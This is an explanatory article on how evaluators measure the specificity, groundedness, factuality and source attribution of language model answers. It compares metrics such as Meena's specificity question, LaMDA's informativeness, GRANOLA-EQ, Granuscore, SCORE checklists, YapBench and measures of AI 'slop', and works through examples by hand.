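# Measuring how specific and well-supported language model answers are, and tracing them to their sources

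## What does it mean for an answer to be specific, grounded and traceable?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly picking a likely next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Evaluators measure whether an LLM's answers to questions are true, how much they tell the reader, whether a source supports them, and where their content came from. An answer can do well on one of these measures and badly on the rest. For example, "it depends on several factors" is true of most things but seldom helps anyone.

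### Where an answer's content comes from

A language model's answer can draw on information in the model's weights and in its input. The weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model continues a text. The input can include documents as well as the question. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) called these two sources parametric and non-parametric memory and built a system that combines them. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. For each question, a search component selected a few passages, and a language model wrote an answer with those passages in its input. Their term for this, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), now generally refers to systems that fetch documents and add them to the model's input before it answers. A RAG system doesn't necessarily show its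 sources. Developers who want explicit references have to add a mechanism for them, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*.

A single sentence can draw on both memories. Lewis and colleagues followed their system as it wrote a quiz clue that named two novels by Ernest Hemingway. A fetched passage strongly influenced the first word of each title, but after that no particular passage mattered much. When they gave the words "The Sun" to a model without any documents, it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* from its weights.

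Content that a model produces from its weights comes with no record of its source. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows, then shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It shifts the same weights again for each new stretch of text, and one public collection of web text runs to 15 trillion tokens, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). The final weights reflect the sum of these shifts, with no link back to the documents. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) describes factual recall as the result of distributed patterns of activity, with no single parameter that encodes a fact. Major developers also keep their training data secret, so an outsider who knew exactly which document to look for might still be unable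 to read it.

Standard training doesn't teach a model to identify the documents its answers come from, but developers can add this step, at least on a small scale. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 documents about invented people, attached an identifier to each, and trained a model to give the identifier of the relevant document along with its answer.

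### One question, four answers

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses a short passage about the musician George Harrison that is enough to show how the main ideas differ. The passage gives Harrison's dates as 25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001, describes him as lead guitarist of the Beatles, and names his debut solo album as *Wonderwall Music*, "released in November 1968". Suppose a user supplies this passage and asks when Harrison's first solo album came out.

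| Answer | Specific? | Supported by the passage? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In November 1968." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "On 25 November 1968." | Yes | No | No |
| "When he was still fairly young." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "On 1 November 1968." | Yes | No | Yes (British release) |

Groundedness is the degree to which a given source supports the claims in an answer, whether or not the source is right. Factuality is whether those claims are true. The two dates that include a day show why evaluators need both terms. The passage doesn't give the day of release, so an evaluator who has only the passage must judge both "25 November" and "1 November" unsupported. To tell which date is true, the evaluator needs another source, such as a discography.

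An answer can also be supported by its source and still be false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user who asks where the games took place according to that document. "On Mars" would be fully grounded even though it is false, and the true answer, "Paris", would contradict the source. Rashkin and colleagues accept that a grounded answer can be false, and leave the quality of the source to other measures.

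Much of the literature uses the word "hallucination", but papers define it differently. Bang and colleagues reserve it for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. By that definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, though the answer is out of date. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a claim that is false relative to a chosen reference, so the same answer is a hallucination if the reference is the present world. The paper gives the example of a passage that lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. If a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, its reply is true but contradicts the passage. "Groundedness" and "factuality" are safer terms because each specifies what the answer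 is checked against.

### Two senses of specificity

In one sense, an answer is specific to the extent that it narrows down the possibilities. Suppose a reader knows only that the album dates from the 1960s, a decade of 3,653 days, and thinks every day equally likely. "In November 1968" leaves 30 of those days and "on 1 November 1968" leaves one. Information theory measures this narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities. The month gives log₂(3653/30), or about 6.9 bits, and the day gives log₂(3653), or about 11.8. But a blind guess at the month would be right about once in 120 tries, and a blind guess at the day only once in 3,653. In general, the more information a statement carries, the less likely it is to be true. The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap stated this rule in 1952, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* calls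 it the inverse range principle. An evaluator who scores answers only on correctness therefore favours less specific ones.

An answer's granularity is the level of detail at which it states a fact. In an example from *InFact* (2025), the question "Where was Barack Obama born?" can be answered correctly with the name of the hospital, "Honolulu" or "United States". *Granuscore* (2026) adds the condition that the underlying fact stays the same while the level of abstraction changes.

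In the other sense, an answer is specific if it suits this question and not many others. Lewis and colleagues used this sense when they asked people to judge specificity, defined as a high mutual dependence between input and output. Google's developers also used it when they scored the replies of their chatbot LaMDA. An answer can be specific in one sense but not the other. "In November 1968" narrows the date sharply, but it also answers the question of when Richard Nixon first won the presidency. "When Harrison was still fairly young" fits a question about Harrison but tells the reader little about the date.

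Coarse wording and vague wording are also different faults. "In the 1960s" is coarse, but it is clear what would make it false. "Fairly young" is vague, because a man of 25 qualifies and a man of 70 does not, but a man of 38 is a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has such borderline cases. For evaluation, wording is vague if it leaves open what would make the statement false. Jargon is specialist vocabulary that the intended reader does not know, so it depends on the audience. "Myocardial infarction" is jargon to most patients but not to a cardiologist.

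### From answers to scores

An answer of several sentences may be right in one place and wrong in another, so evaluators usually split it into claims, which are single statements that a reader can check separately. Liu and colleagues invent a news report in which a company's revenue of $2.1 billion falls short of analysts' expectations. From a summary of the report, they take three claims: that revenue was $2.1 billion, that the company exceeded expectations, and that its chief executive praised a strong performance. The report supports the first claim and contradicts the other two, so one claim in three has support. Evaluators need to keep qualifiers when they split an answer, because an evaluator who shortens "X is likely true" to "X is true" grades a claim the model did not make.

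A source entails a claim if a reader who accepts the source would also accept the claim. Rashkin and colleagues turn this into an intuitive test of whether one can reasonably say "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim. A reply such as "he was 25 years old" first needs its context restored, giving "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The passage doesn't state his age, but the reader can work it out by subtraction, so the claim passes. Other cases depend on what the reader already knows. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films entail a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy.

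Because human readers are slow and expensive, evaluators often use an LLM judge instead, a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. If the judge receives 20 claims from an answer along with their source and marks 17 as supported, the answer scores 0.85. The judge can also make mistakes. If human readers agree with 18 of its 20 verdicts, the agreement rate is 90%.

Precision is the share of the items a system picked out that are right, and recall is the share of the right items that it picked out. Evaluators adapt both measures to citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. For example, an answer might have ten claims and eight citations. If six of the citations support their claims, precision is 6/8, or 0.75. If five of the ten claims are fully supported, recall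 is 0.5. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a precision of 1.0 with a recall of 0.1 gives an F1 of only 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

### What supports an answer and what caused it

Researchers use the word "attribution" both for finding citations and for tracing the effects of training data. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call the first "corroborative attribution" and the second "contributive attribution". Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports an answer, even if the model never used it. Contributive attribution finds the data that caused the model to give the answer, and these data may not support it.

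Both kinds of attribution assign a score to a piece of the answer paired with a candidate source. In the corroborative case, the score is 1 if the source corroborates the piece and 0 if it does not. "Corroborates" can mean that the source contains the same words, contains a paraphrase, or entails the claim. The score does not depend on the model, so if a different model gave the same answer, the same sources would corroborate it.

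In the contributive case, Worledge and colleagues compare the model with a counterfactual model, trained on the same data minus one source. They measure the difference either by the change in loss, a number that rises as the model gives the answer a lower probability, or by whether the answer changes in meaning. Suppose a model puts the diameter of the moon at "3,475 kilometers". If it would have written "At least 3,000 kilometers" without a certain source, that source contributed by the second measure. If it would have written "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute by that measure, because the meaning is the same, although the loss may well have changed.

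Retraining a large model once for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate each document's effect instead. Methods that rank training examples by their contribution to a given output are called training data attribution. One family of these methods, influence functions, uses gradients to estimate how giving one example more weight would change the loss.

Contributive and corroborative attribution can identify different documents. Suppose the model answered "On 1 November 1968" with no passage in the input, that its training data included an old fan page with that date, and that without the page it would have answered "in late 1968". Contributive attribution would then identify the fan page. If a record label published a discography with the same date after training ended, the discography would corroborate the answer but could not have caused it. The fan page might have contributed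 even if it was too garbled for any reader to make out the date, in which case it would not corroborate the answer.

If a thousand pages in the training data gave the date, removing any one of them would probably not change the answer. Under the definition of contribution, none of the pages would then count as contributing, even though together they are the reason for the answer. Worledge and colleagues themselves doubt that one source among so many has a noticeable effect, and they suggest looking at groups of sources.

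They also restrict contributive attribution to training data. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, extend it to documents in the input. They delete a sentence from the input and measure how far the probability of the answer falls, which takes much less compute than the equivalent experiment on training data. The wrong answer "On 25 November 1968" could arise in this setting if the model combined the day of Harrison's birth with the month of the album's release. Corroborative attribution would find no source for it, but contributive attribution would point to the passage, and a developer could see what went wrong. Brink and colleagues use the term "contributive attribution" for a coarser question, whether an answer came mainly from the input or from the weights.

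### Who needs these measurements

Brink and colleagues open with the case of Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for what its chatbot told a customer about bereavement fares. In their retelling, the chatbot confirms that the customer has 90 days to claim the fare, under a rule that never existed. A customer in that position needs corroboration, which means checking whether the airline's published policy supports the answer. The airline's developers also need to know what caused the answer, because an outdated policy page in the input requires a different fix from a guess based on the model's weights.

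Most readers of cited answers need only one or two good sources per claim. Authors who want payment for the use of their work need a complete list of the training documents that contributed, because anyone left off the list would not be paid. A regulator checking that a developer has removed someone's personal data also needs a complete list, because an empty one is not evidence of removal if the method overlooks sources. Auditors who suspect that a model has memorised a text need both kinds of attribution. Worledge and colleagues count an output as memorised only if it exactly matches a training document that also strongly influenced it. A lawyer who drafts a rental contract with a model needs to know separately whether local law supports the clauses and whether the model borrowed them from contracts written for another state.

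## How is the specificity of an answer measured?

Chatbot developers first had people rate whether a reply fits its conversation. Later methods grade how precisely an answer states a fact, or check whether it contains the details a task requires. Because these methods measure different things, they can rank the same two answers differently.

### Does the reply fit this conversation?

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, trained on social media conversations. Its developers noticed that a chatbot can score well with dull replies if raters check only whether the replies make sense. To show this, they wrote GenericBot, which replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real conversational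 model.

In one method, raters answer two questions about each reply. They first decide whether it makes sense in context, and fail it if it is confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If it passes, they decide whether it is specific to that context. For example, if one speaker says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is not specific, because it would suit dozens of other conversations, but a reply about Roger Federer is.

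The final score is the average of the percentages of sensible and specific replies. Since a reply that makes no sense also counts as not specific, a specific reply earns one point, a sensible but generic one earns half a point, and any other reply earns nothing. GenericBot's 70% and 0% average to 35%, while DialoGPT's 62% and 39% average to 51%, so the score correctly ranks DialoGPT higher. Human conversation scored 86%, with 97% of replies sensible, so only about 75% of human replies counted as specific. A perfect score is unrealistic because a generic reply such as "ok" is sometimes the natural thing to say.

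Raters found it harder to judge whether a reply was specific than whether it made sense. Five people rated each of 1,477 replies, and they agreed 76% of the time on sense but 66% on specificity. Some of that agreement is chance, since two people guessing at random between "yes" and "no" would agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.42 for sense and 0.30 for specificity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement this low is less of a problem for an average over a thousand replies than for the rating of a single reply.

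Evaluators can now put the same question to an LLM judge, but the judge's answer depends on how they phrase it. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five wordings of each question, which human annotators considered largely equivalent. When the question was whether a reply is specific, agreement between a judge's verdicts under the five wordings averaged only 0.39 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. It ranged from 0.23 for Llama 3.3 to 0.55 for GPT-4o. In a separate check that repeated identical prompts, agreement was 0.89, so randomness in the judges explains little of the disagreement between wordings. The judges did not include the strongest models of 2026.

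Some evaluators grade specificity on a scale instead of asking for a yes or no. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) prompts an LLM judge to rate an argument's specificity from 1 to 5, considering clarity, detail and context. An argument can be clear but have no detail, so a single grade doesn't show which of these qualities it reflects.

### Replies that fit but say little

In *LaMDA*, a paper on Google's next chatbot, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) kept both Meena questions and the tennis example, and told raters to choose "not specific" if in doubt. By their standard, "Me too" is not a specific reply to "I love Eurovision", but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is, although the added words only repeat the topic. They also imagined a chatbot that explains how to throw a ball by telling the user to pick it up and then throw it. This reply passes both questions because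 it makes sense and fits what the user asked, but the user learns nothing from it.

They added a rating for "interestingness" to separate such replies from better ones. An explanation of how to hold the ball and swing the arms gets a higher rating, but wit and surprise also raise it, so it does not measure detail alone.

Two of LaMDA's other measures concern facts. Thoppilan and colleagues defined groundedness as the share of replies with claims about the outside world that authoritative sources can support. Informativeness has the same numerator, but its denominator is all replies. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies, 40 of them make such claims, and sources support 30 of the 40:

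- groundedness = 30/40 = 75%
- informativeness = 30/100 = 30%

If the developers then make the chatbot so cautious that only 10 replies contain claims, all of them supported, groundedness rises to 100% and informativeness falls to 10%. A reply such as "That's a great idea" lowers informativeness without changing groundedness, because it contains no claims.

LaMDA reached 73.2% on groundedness. Its raters looked for support with a search tool instead of checking against one given source, so the figure is closer to factuality than to groundedness in the sense used for RAG systems. Informativeness is also a coarse measure because it counts replies, so one that calls Rafael Nadal a tennis player counts as much as one that lists every tournament he has won.

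### Answers graded by level of detail

For short factual questions, evaluators can grade how specific an answer is by listing the correct answers from fine to coarse. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, made such lists for 12,452 questions to create the dataset GRANOLA-EQ. They took an existing set of questions, used the public database Wikidata to look up short descriptions of the people, places and things involved, and prompted a language model to write coarser versions of each answer. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the list runs from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England.

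The researchers checked 358 of the answers by hand and found all of them true. In about 6% of cases, though, an answer was trivial, such as "a music label" in reply to a question about which music label represents a singer. In about 9%, an answer was no coarser than the one before it.

To score a model's answer, a program looks for the finest answer on the list that shares enough words with it. Any match counts as accurate. Informativeness depends on the position *i* of the match:

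informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1))

A wrong answer gets 0. The parameter λ controls how fast credit falls. With λ = 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea gets 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37. With λ = 0.1, England would get 0.82. The definition doesn't set λ, so two evaluators can compare scores only if they choose the same value. Each step down the list reduces the credit by the same proportion, even if one step loses far more information than another.

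Matching by shared words can give too much credit. One question asks where the writer Tilly Armstrong died, and the full answer is Carshalton. The answer "London" matched "London Borough of Sutton" on the list, although the borough is only a small part of London.

Even so, scoring with the graded lists finds correct answers that ordinary scoring misses. Google's PaLM 2-L matched the standard answer on 49.5% of the questions and only a coarser one on another 5.6%. A common alternative is to score how close an answer is in meaning to the standard one. BLEURT, a model that does this, gave those coarser answers an average of 0.28, hardly more than the 0.26 it gave to wrong ones. Some of the coarser answers may be guesses, however. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name. They built the dataset partly to test whether models can give a coarser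 answer when unsure.

### A granularity score for any sentence

GRANOLA-EQ works only for questions that come with a graded list. *Granuscore* describes a program that scores the granularity of any English text without one:

1. The program picks out the phrases that refer to something, such as "San Diego".
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a point in space. Its developers trained it on WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that general concepts lie near the centre and particular ones farther out. The space is hyperbolic, which means that room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. That suits a hierarchy with a few general concepts and a great many particular ones.
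3. The program records the point's distance from the centre, along with its similarity and distance to 999 fixed reference points, which represent randomly chosen Wikidata entries.
4. A set of decision trees combines these measurements into one number. The developers trained the trees on 6,702 questions from GRANOLA-EQ, with the levels rescaled to run from 1 for the finest answer to 4 for the coarsest.
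5. The program converts that number into a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns, where a lower score means finer detail. It averages the phrases in each sentence and, for a longer text, averages the 80% of sentences with the lowest scores.

The sentence "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29.32. The score rises to 40.34 when "California" replaces "San Diego", and to 54.77 with "the United States". The score reflects how precisely the text names things, not how much it tells the reader. In the developers' example, adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" gives the reader another fact but leaves the skateboarder and the competition at the same level of detail.

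On questions kept out of the training data, the program put 89.03% of answer pairs in the right order when both answers came from the same question, and 83.76% when they came from different questions, such as "skateboarder" and "California". Most of this accuracy comes from distance from the centre, which alone gets 87.86% and 80.82%. Counting words does no better than chance. GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to rate granularity from 1 to 4, got 81.58% and 76.76%.

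The developers also scored the introductions and related-work sections of 978 scientific papers. They expected introductions to be coarser, because related-work sections name particular methods and datasets, and the scores matched this expectation in 68.71% of papers. That figure is slightly inflated because they tried dozens of averaging rules on the same papers and kept the best. A plain average gave 67.48%. They did not check the scores against human judgments of granularity, and a language model produced the GRANOLA-EQ levels that the program learned from.

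### Checklists for a particular task

Detail is useful only if the reader needs it. An engineer who asks how hurricanes threaten a bridge may need to know where, when and how severely, and a general score doesn't show whether the answer covers those points. In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) used a checklist instead. They generated 1,412 question-answer pairs for 40 professions and seven natural hazards. An LLM wrote each answer with five retrieved research abstracts in its input.

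A program splits each answer into claims, and three LLM judges check every claim for the type of hazard, the place, the time and the intensity. A judge answers "yes" if the claim states the detail and the abstracts support it, "no" if they don't support it, and "n/a" if the claim doesn't mention it. The program takes the majority verdict on each detail of a claim, then averages these verdicts for each detail, leaving out "n/a". It combines the averages with weights of 0.6 for hazard, 0.2 for place and 0.1 each for time and intensity.

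The result is partly a groundedness score, and it does not penalise omission. Suppose one answer makes five claims about hurricanes, all supported, and gives no place, time or intensity. Only the hazard counts, so the answer scores 1. A second answer also names a place in each of its five claims, with support for four, and gives one time frame that the abstracts don't support. Its score is lower, although it tells the engineer more:

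(0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.84

Shomee and colleagues excluded "n/a" verdicts so that details that rarely come up, such as intensity, would not lower the score. An evaluator could keep that rule and still reveal the first answer's weakness by also reporting how many claims mention each detail.

To test the checklist, ten annotators applied it to 50 of the pairs, with two annotators for each pair.

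| Detail | Agreement between annotators | Fleiss' kappa | Annotators and GPT-4o | Annotators and Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 92% | 0.67 | 88% | 88% |
| Place | 86% | 0.68 | 77% | 73% |
| Intensity | 78% | 0.46 | 75% | 59% |
| Time | 52% | 0.26 | 45% | 40% |

Time caused the most disagreement. One answer predicted effects over the "next 30–50 years", a range that none of the abstracts gave. The annotators marked it "yes" because the answer did state a time. GPT-4o marked it "n/a" for being too vague, and Qwen3-8B marked it "no" because the sources didn't support the range. The percentages are rough because they come from only 50 pairs, but a checklist needs a rule for times that are vague or unsupported.

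SCORE also tests how much an answer depends on its question. The researchers change the hazard or the place in the question, generate a new answer and measure how similar it is to the old one. If advice about wildfires in San Diego hardly changes when the question is about hurricanes in Miami, it was probably generic. Gemini 2.5's answers changed less than GPT-4o's, and Shomee and colleagues suggest this is because Gemini's were more general.

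### Longer answers are not always more specific

People tend to rate longer sentences as more specific. In the human ratings that *Granuscore* draws on, the correlation between length and specificity runs from 0.45 for tweets to 0.68 for Yelp reviews. Any proposed measure of specificity might therefore be detecting little more than length. However, combining Granuscore with length explained 4 to 12 percentage points more of the variation in the ratings than length alone.

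Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, separated length from content more directly, though they studied descriptions of images rather than answers to questions. They took 5,000 photographs with human-written captions and had GPT-4o-mini lengthen each caption in two ways. The "verbose" version adds words but no information. For example, girls playing a video game become girls "engaged in the activity of playing a video game". The "composite" version combines details from five people's captions of the same photograph, adding that the girls are sitting side by side and using a Nintendo Wii.

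One study measured the specificity of photograph descriptions against a contrast set, a collection of alternatives that a good description should rule out. A matching model scored how well each description fit its own photograph and 4,999 others, and the researchers used the scores to rank the photographs. If a description fit many photographs, its own ranked poorly. On average, the right photograph ranked about 12th for composite descriptions, 27th for the original captions and 34th for verbose ones. The small gap between original and verbose captions may be an artefact, because the matching model had probably seen the originals in training. Composite descriptions still outperformed verbose ones after the researchers controlled for length. Thirty people who compared composite and verbose descriptions of similar length also preferred the composite ones.

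The way a developer limits length also affects specificity. Asking GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible made its descriptions shorter and slightly more specific than with no limit. A 200-character cap produced less specific descriptions than the request for concision, even at the same length. Kapur and colleagues suggest that a cap may cut descriptions off arbitrarily, while a request for concision leads the model to select the important details.

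Applying the method to written answers would require a contrast set of other possible facts, or of other questions the answer might suit. Padding would show up only indirectly, as extra words that don't rule out any of these alternatives, whereas other measures are designed to detect empty wording directly.

### One pair of answers, scored by each method

Suppose a user asks where Tony Hawk was born. One model answers San Diego and another answers the United States, and both are correct. The Granuscore figures below are published. The other entries were worked out by hand from each method's rules, assuming that a source supports both answers and that the graded list runs from San Diego to California to the United States.

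| Method | "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego." | "Tony Hawk was born in the United States." |
|---|---|---|
| Meena's specificity question | Specific | Specific |
| LaMDA's informativeness | Counts as informative | Counts as informative |
| GRANOLA-EQ informativeness (λ = 0.5) | 1 | 0.37 |
| Granuscore (lower is finer) | 29.32 | 54.77 |
| Checklist in the style of SCORE | Place stated and supported | Place stated and supported |
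| Contrast set of other people | Fits few of them | Fits many of them |
| Word count | 7 | 8 |

Three of the methods give both answers the same score, and a fourth, word count, scores the less specific answer higher. Meena's raters judge only whether a reply suits the conversation, and both answers do. LaMDA's informativeness metric and the checklist give credit for any supported fact or place, however general.

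The methods differ in how they score a wrong answer, such as "Tony Hawk was born in Los Angeles". GRANOLA-EQ gives it 0, a checklist marks the place as unsupported, and a Meena rater who knew the facts would mark it as not making sense. Granuscore doesn't check whether an answer is true, so it would probably give Los Angeles a score close to that of San Diego, the correct answer.

Granuscore also does not depend on the question. If the user had asked which country Hawk was born in, "the United States" would be exactly the right level of detail and would come first in a graded list for that question, but its Granuscore would still be 54.77.

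## How can vague or jargon-heavy answers be detected?

An answer can fail to inform a reader because it is vaguely worded, hedges, hides its content in padding, or uses terms the reader doesn't know. Critics often treat these faults as one, but a program that finds one may miss the others. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils in a town 3,000 metres above sea level. The answer is about 90 °C.

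| Fault | Example | What a detector could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | "Somewhat lower than usual." | Whether readers agree on what would make it false |
| Hedging | "It may be about 90 °C, depending on the weather." | Words such as "may", and whether the evidence is really uncertain |
| Padding | "Great question! Boiling matters in kitchens everywhere. The answer is about 90 °C." | How much text can go without losing information |
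| Unexplained jargon | "About 90 °C, the saturation temperature at 70 kPa." | Terms that are rare in what the reader usually reads and that come without a definition |

Vague wording makes the claim itself unclear, since nobody can say how many degrees count as "somewhat". A hedge leaves the claim clear but weakens the commitment to it. In this example the hedge is accurate, because the boiling point depends on air pressure, which changes with the weather. The jargon is accurate too, because "saturation temperature" is an engineer's term for the boiling point at a given pressure. A detector that only searched for hedges and technical terms would flag two correct answers.

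### Padding and the shortest sufficient answer

One way to measure padding is to compare a reply with the shortest reply that would have been enough. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a test called YapBench on this idea. It has 304 prompts: 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 messages that are too unclear to answer, such as "help" or a row of dots. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply they still considered correct, clear and sufficient. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell". The score is the number of extra characters:

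YapScore = max(0, length of the reply − length of the shortest sufficient reply)

A model's overall score is the average of its median scores on three types of prompt. Medians keep a few enormous replies from dominating. Among 76 models available by the end of 2025, the averages ran from 23 extra characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21 between release date and score. A model's average can hide large differences between prompt types. GPT-5 typically added only 8.5 characters to a factual answer but 272.5 to its reply to an unclear message, where a short request for clarification would have been enough.

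The score penalizes all extra text, even when it is useful. In one of the paper's examples, the shortest sufficient answer to a question about the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0". A reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and notes that pressure and impurities can shift the freezing point gets a penalty of 146 characters. Most people asking don't need the note, but someone working with salt water does. The score also doesn't measure correctness. "Sydney" would get a perfect 0 as the capital of Australia because it is shorter than "Canberra". Borisov and colleagues left out a correctness check because they considered their questions trivial for any modern chatbot, but an evaluator using the method on harder questions would need one.

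Long answers seldom have a single shortest version to compare with. Borisov and colleagues describe an alternative called ConCISE, in which an LLM shortens the answer in several ways and a judge checks whether the meaning and names are preserved. If the LLM can remove much of the text without losing either, the answer was redundant. This detects repetition but would miss a paragraph of irrelevant facts, because removing it changes the meaning. The result also depends on which model does the shortening.

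An LLM judge that is only asked to pick the better of two answers is unlikely to penalise padding. In earlier studies that Borisov and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality, and on some very easy questions it preferred a long wrong answer to a short correct one. Human ratings of specificity show a similar bias towards length.

### What people mean by "slop"

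"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI system. To find out what people mean by it, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people for definitions, most of them from language technology, machine learning and writing. They sorted the replies into three themes with seven labels:

- **Information utility:** density and relevance
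- **Information quality:** factuality and bias
- **Style quality:** structure, coherence and tone

Density is the amount of substance relative to the length of the text, and relevance is whether that substance suits the task. In one example, someone asks how to improve a marathon time and is told that running is good for the heart and mood. A density measure might pass this reply because it contains real information, but the reply doesn't answer the question.

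The taxonomy doesn't separate the four faults in the table above. Shaib and colleagues include vagueness under density, which covers both filler words and generic statements that would fit almost any context. They put needless jargon under tone, together with wordiness and unnatural phrasing. An editor who marks a passage for "density" may therefore mean that it is vague, padded, or both.

### Two ways to measure density

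Shaib and colleagues propose two automatic measures of density. One is idea density, which uses parts of speech as a rough stand-in for ideas. A program counts the verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, adjusts the count for certain common sequences, and divides by the number of words. A higher figure is supposed to mean more information. The raw count, before any adjustments, can be worked out by hand for two sentences:

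- "George Harrison released Wonderwall Music in November 1968." The ideas are "released" and "in", so the density is 2/8 = 0.25.
- "It is increasingly important to carefully consider various complex and interrelated factors." The ideas are "is", "increasingly", "important", "carefully", "consider", "various", "complex", "and" and "interrelated", so the density is 9/12 = 0.75.

The empty sentence scores three times as high on idea density as the informative one. Treating "is important" as a single idea would only lower the empty sentence's score to 0.67. Names add to the word count but not to the idea count, while each added adjective raises both. Idea density might distinguish between texts that use names and adjectives at similar rates, but it doesn't measure whether the words make a claim more specific.

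The other measure uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to estimate how predictable a text is. At each point in the text, GPT-2 gives every possible next token a probability *p*. The entropy at that point is the average surprise to expect:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Shaib and colleagues calculate the mean entropy over a text and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is higher when entropy is less even across the text. They interpret a higher mean as a sign of lower information density.

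This interpretation is hard to reconcile with information theory, in which a less predictable message carries more information. Stock phrases are easy to predict. After "at the end of the", a language model would put much of its probability on "day", so the entropy would be low and the cliché would count as dense. The interpretation works better for other empty phrases. After "it is important to consider various", words such as "factors", "options" and "aspects" all fit, so the entropy is high, although none of them would tell the reader much. Empty text can therefore have either low or high entropy.

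Elsewhere the paper lists the measure as surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* for the token that appears. Surprisal can differ sharply from entropy at a single point. In the case with an entropy of 0.24 bits, one of the unlikely tokens would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits. A measure of information should give an unexpected name or number a high score, and surprisal does, but it also gives typing errors a high score. Before using either measure, an evaluator needs to check on labelled texts whether empty writing scores high or low.

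### How well do people and programs agree about slop?

Shaib and colleagues hired three professional copy-editors to label news articles, some written by people and some by AI, and short answers to search queries. All three labelled the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could compare their judgments.

The editors first judged whether each text as a whole was slop. The three pairs of editors agreed about as often as chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11). They agreed more on which passages were faulty, with 64% to 80% overlap in the text they highlighted, depending on the pair.

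For the density label, agreement among all three editors was 0.55 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure suited to rare labels. The researchers treat anything above 0.5 as dependable, but agreement varied widely between pairs of editors. Two of the editors reached 0.94, largely because both rarely used the label and so agreed that the fault was absent. Their agreement with the third editor, who highlighted more than twice as many passages per text as either of them, was only 0.23 and 0.30.

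Across all the texts, those with more passages marked under any of the seven labels were more likely to be judged slop overall. In news articles, density and relevance were among the significant predictors. In the search answers, factual errors and poor structure mattered most, perhaps because answers of around 55 words leave little room for padding.

Shaib and colleagues next tested whether statistical models could predict the verdicts from features of the text. They evaluated the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen slop text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-slop text, so guessing gives 0.5. The best set of features described only grammar, such as how deeply clauses are nested, and reached 0.64 with one type of model and 0.68 with another. The set that included the density measure did worse over the whole collection.

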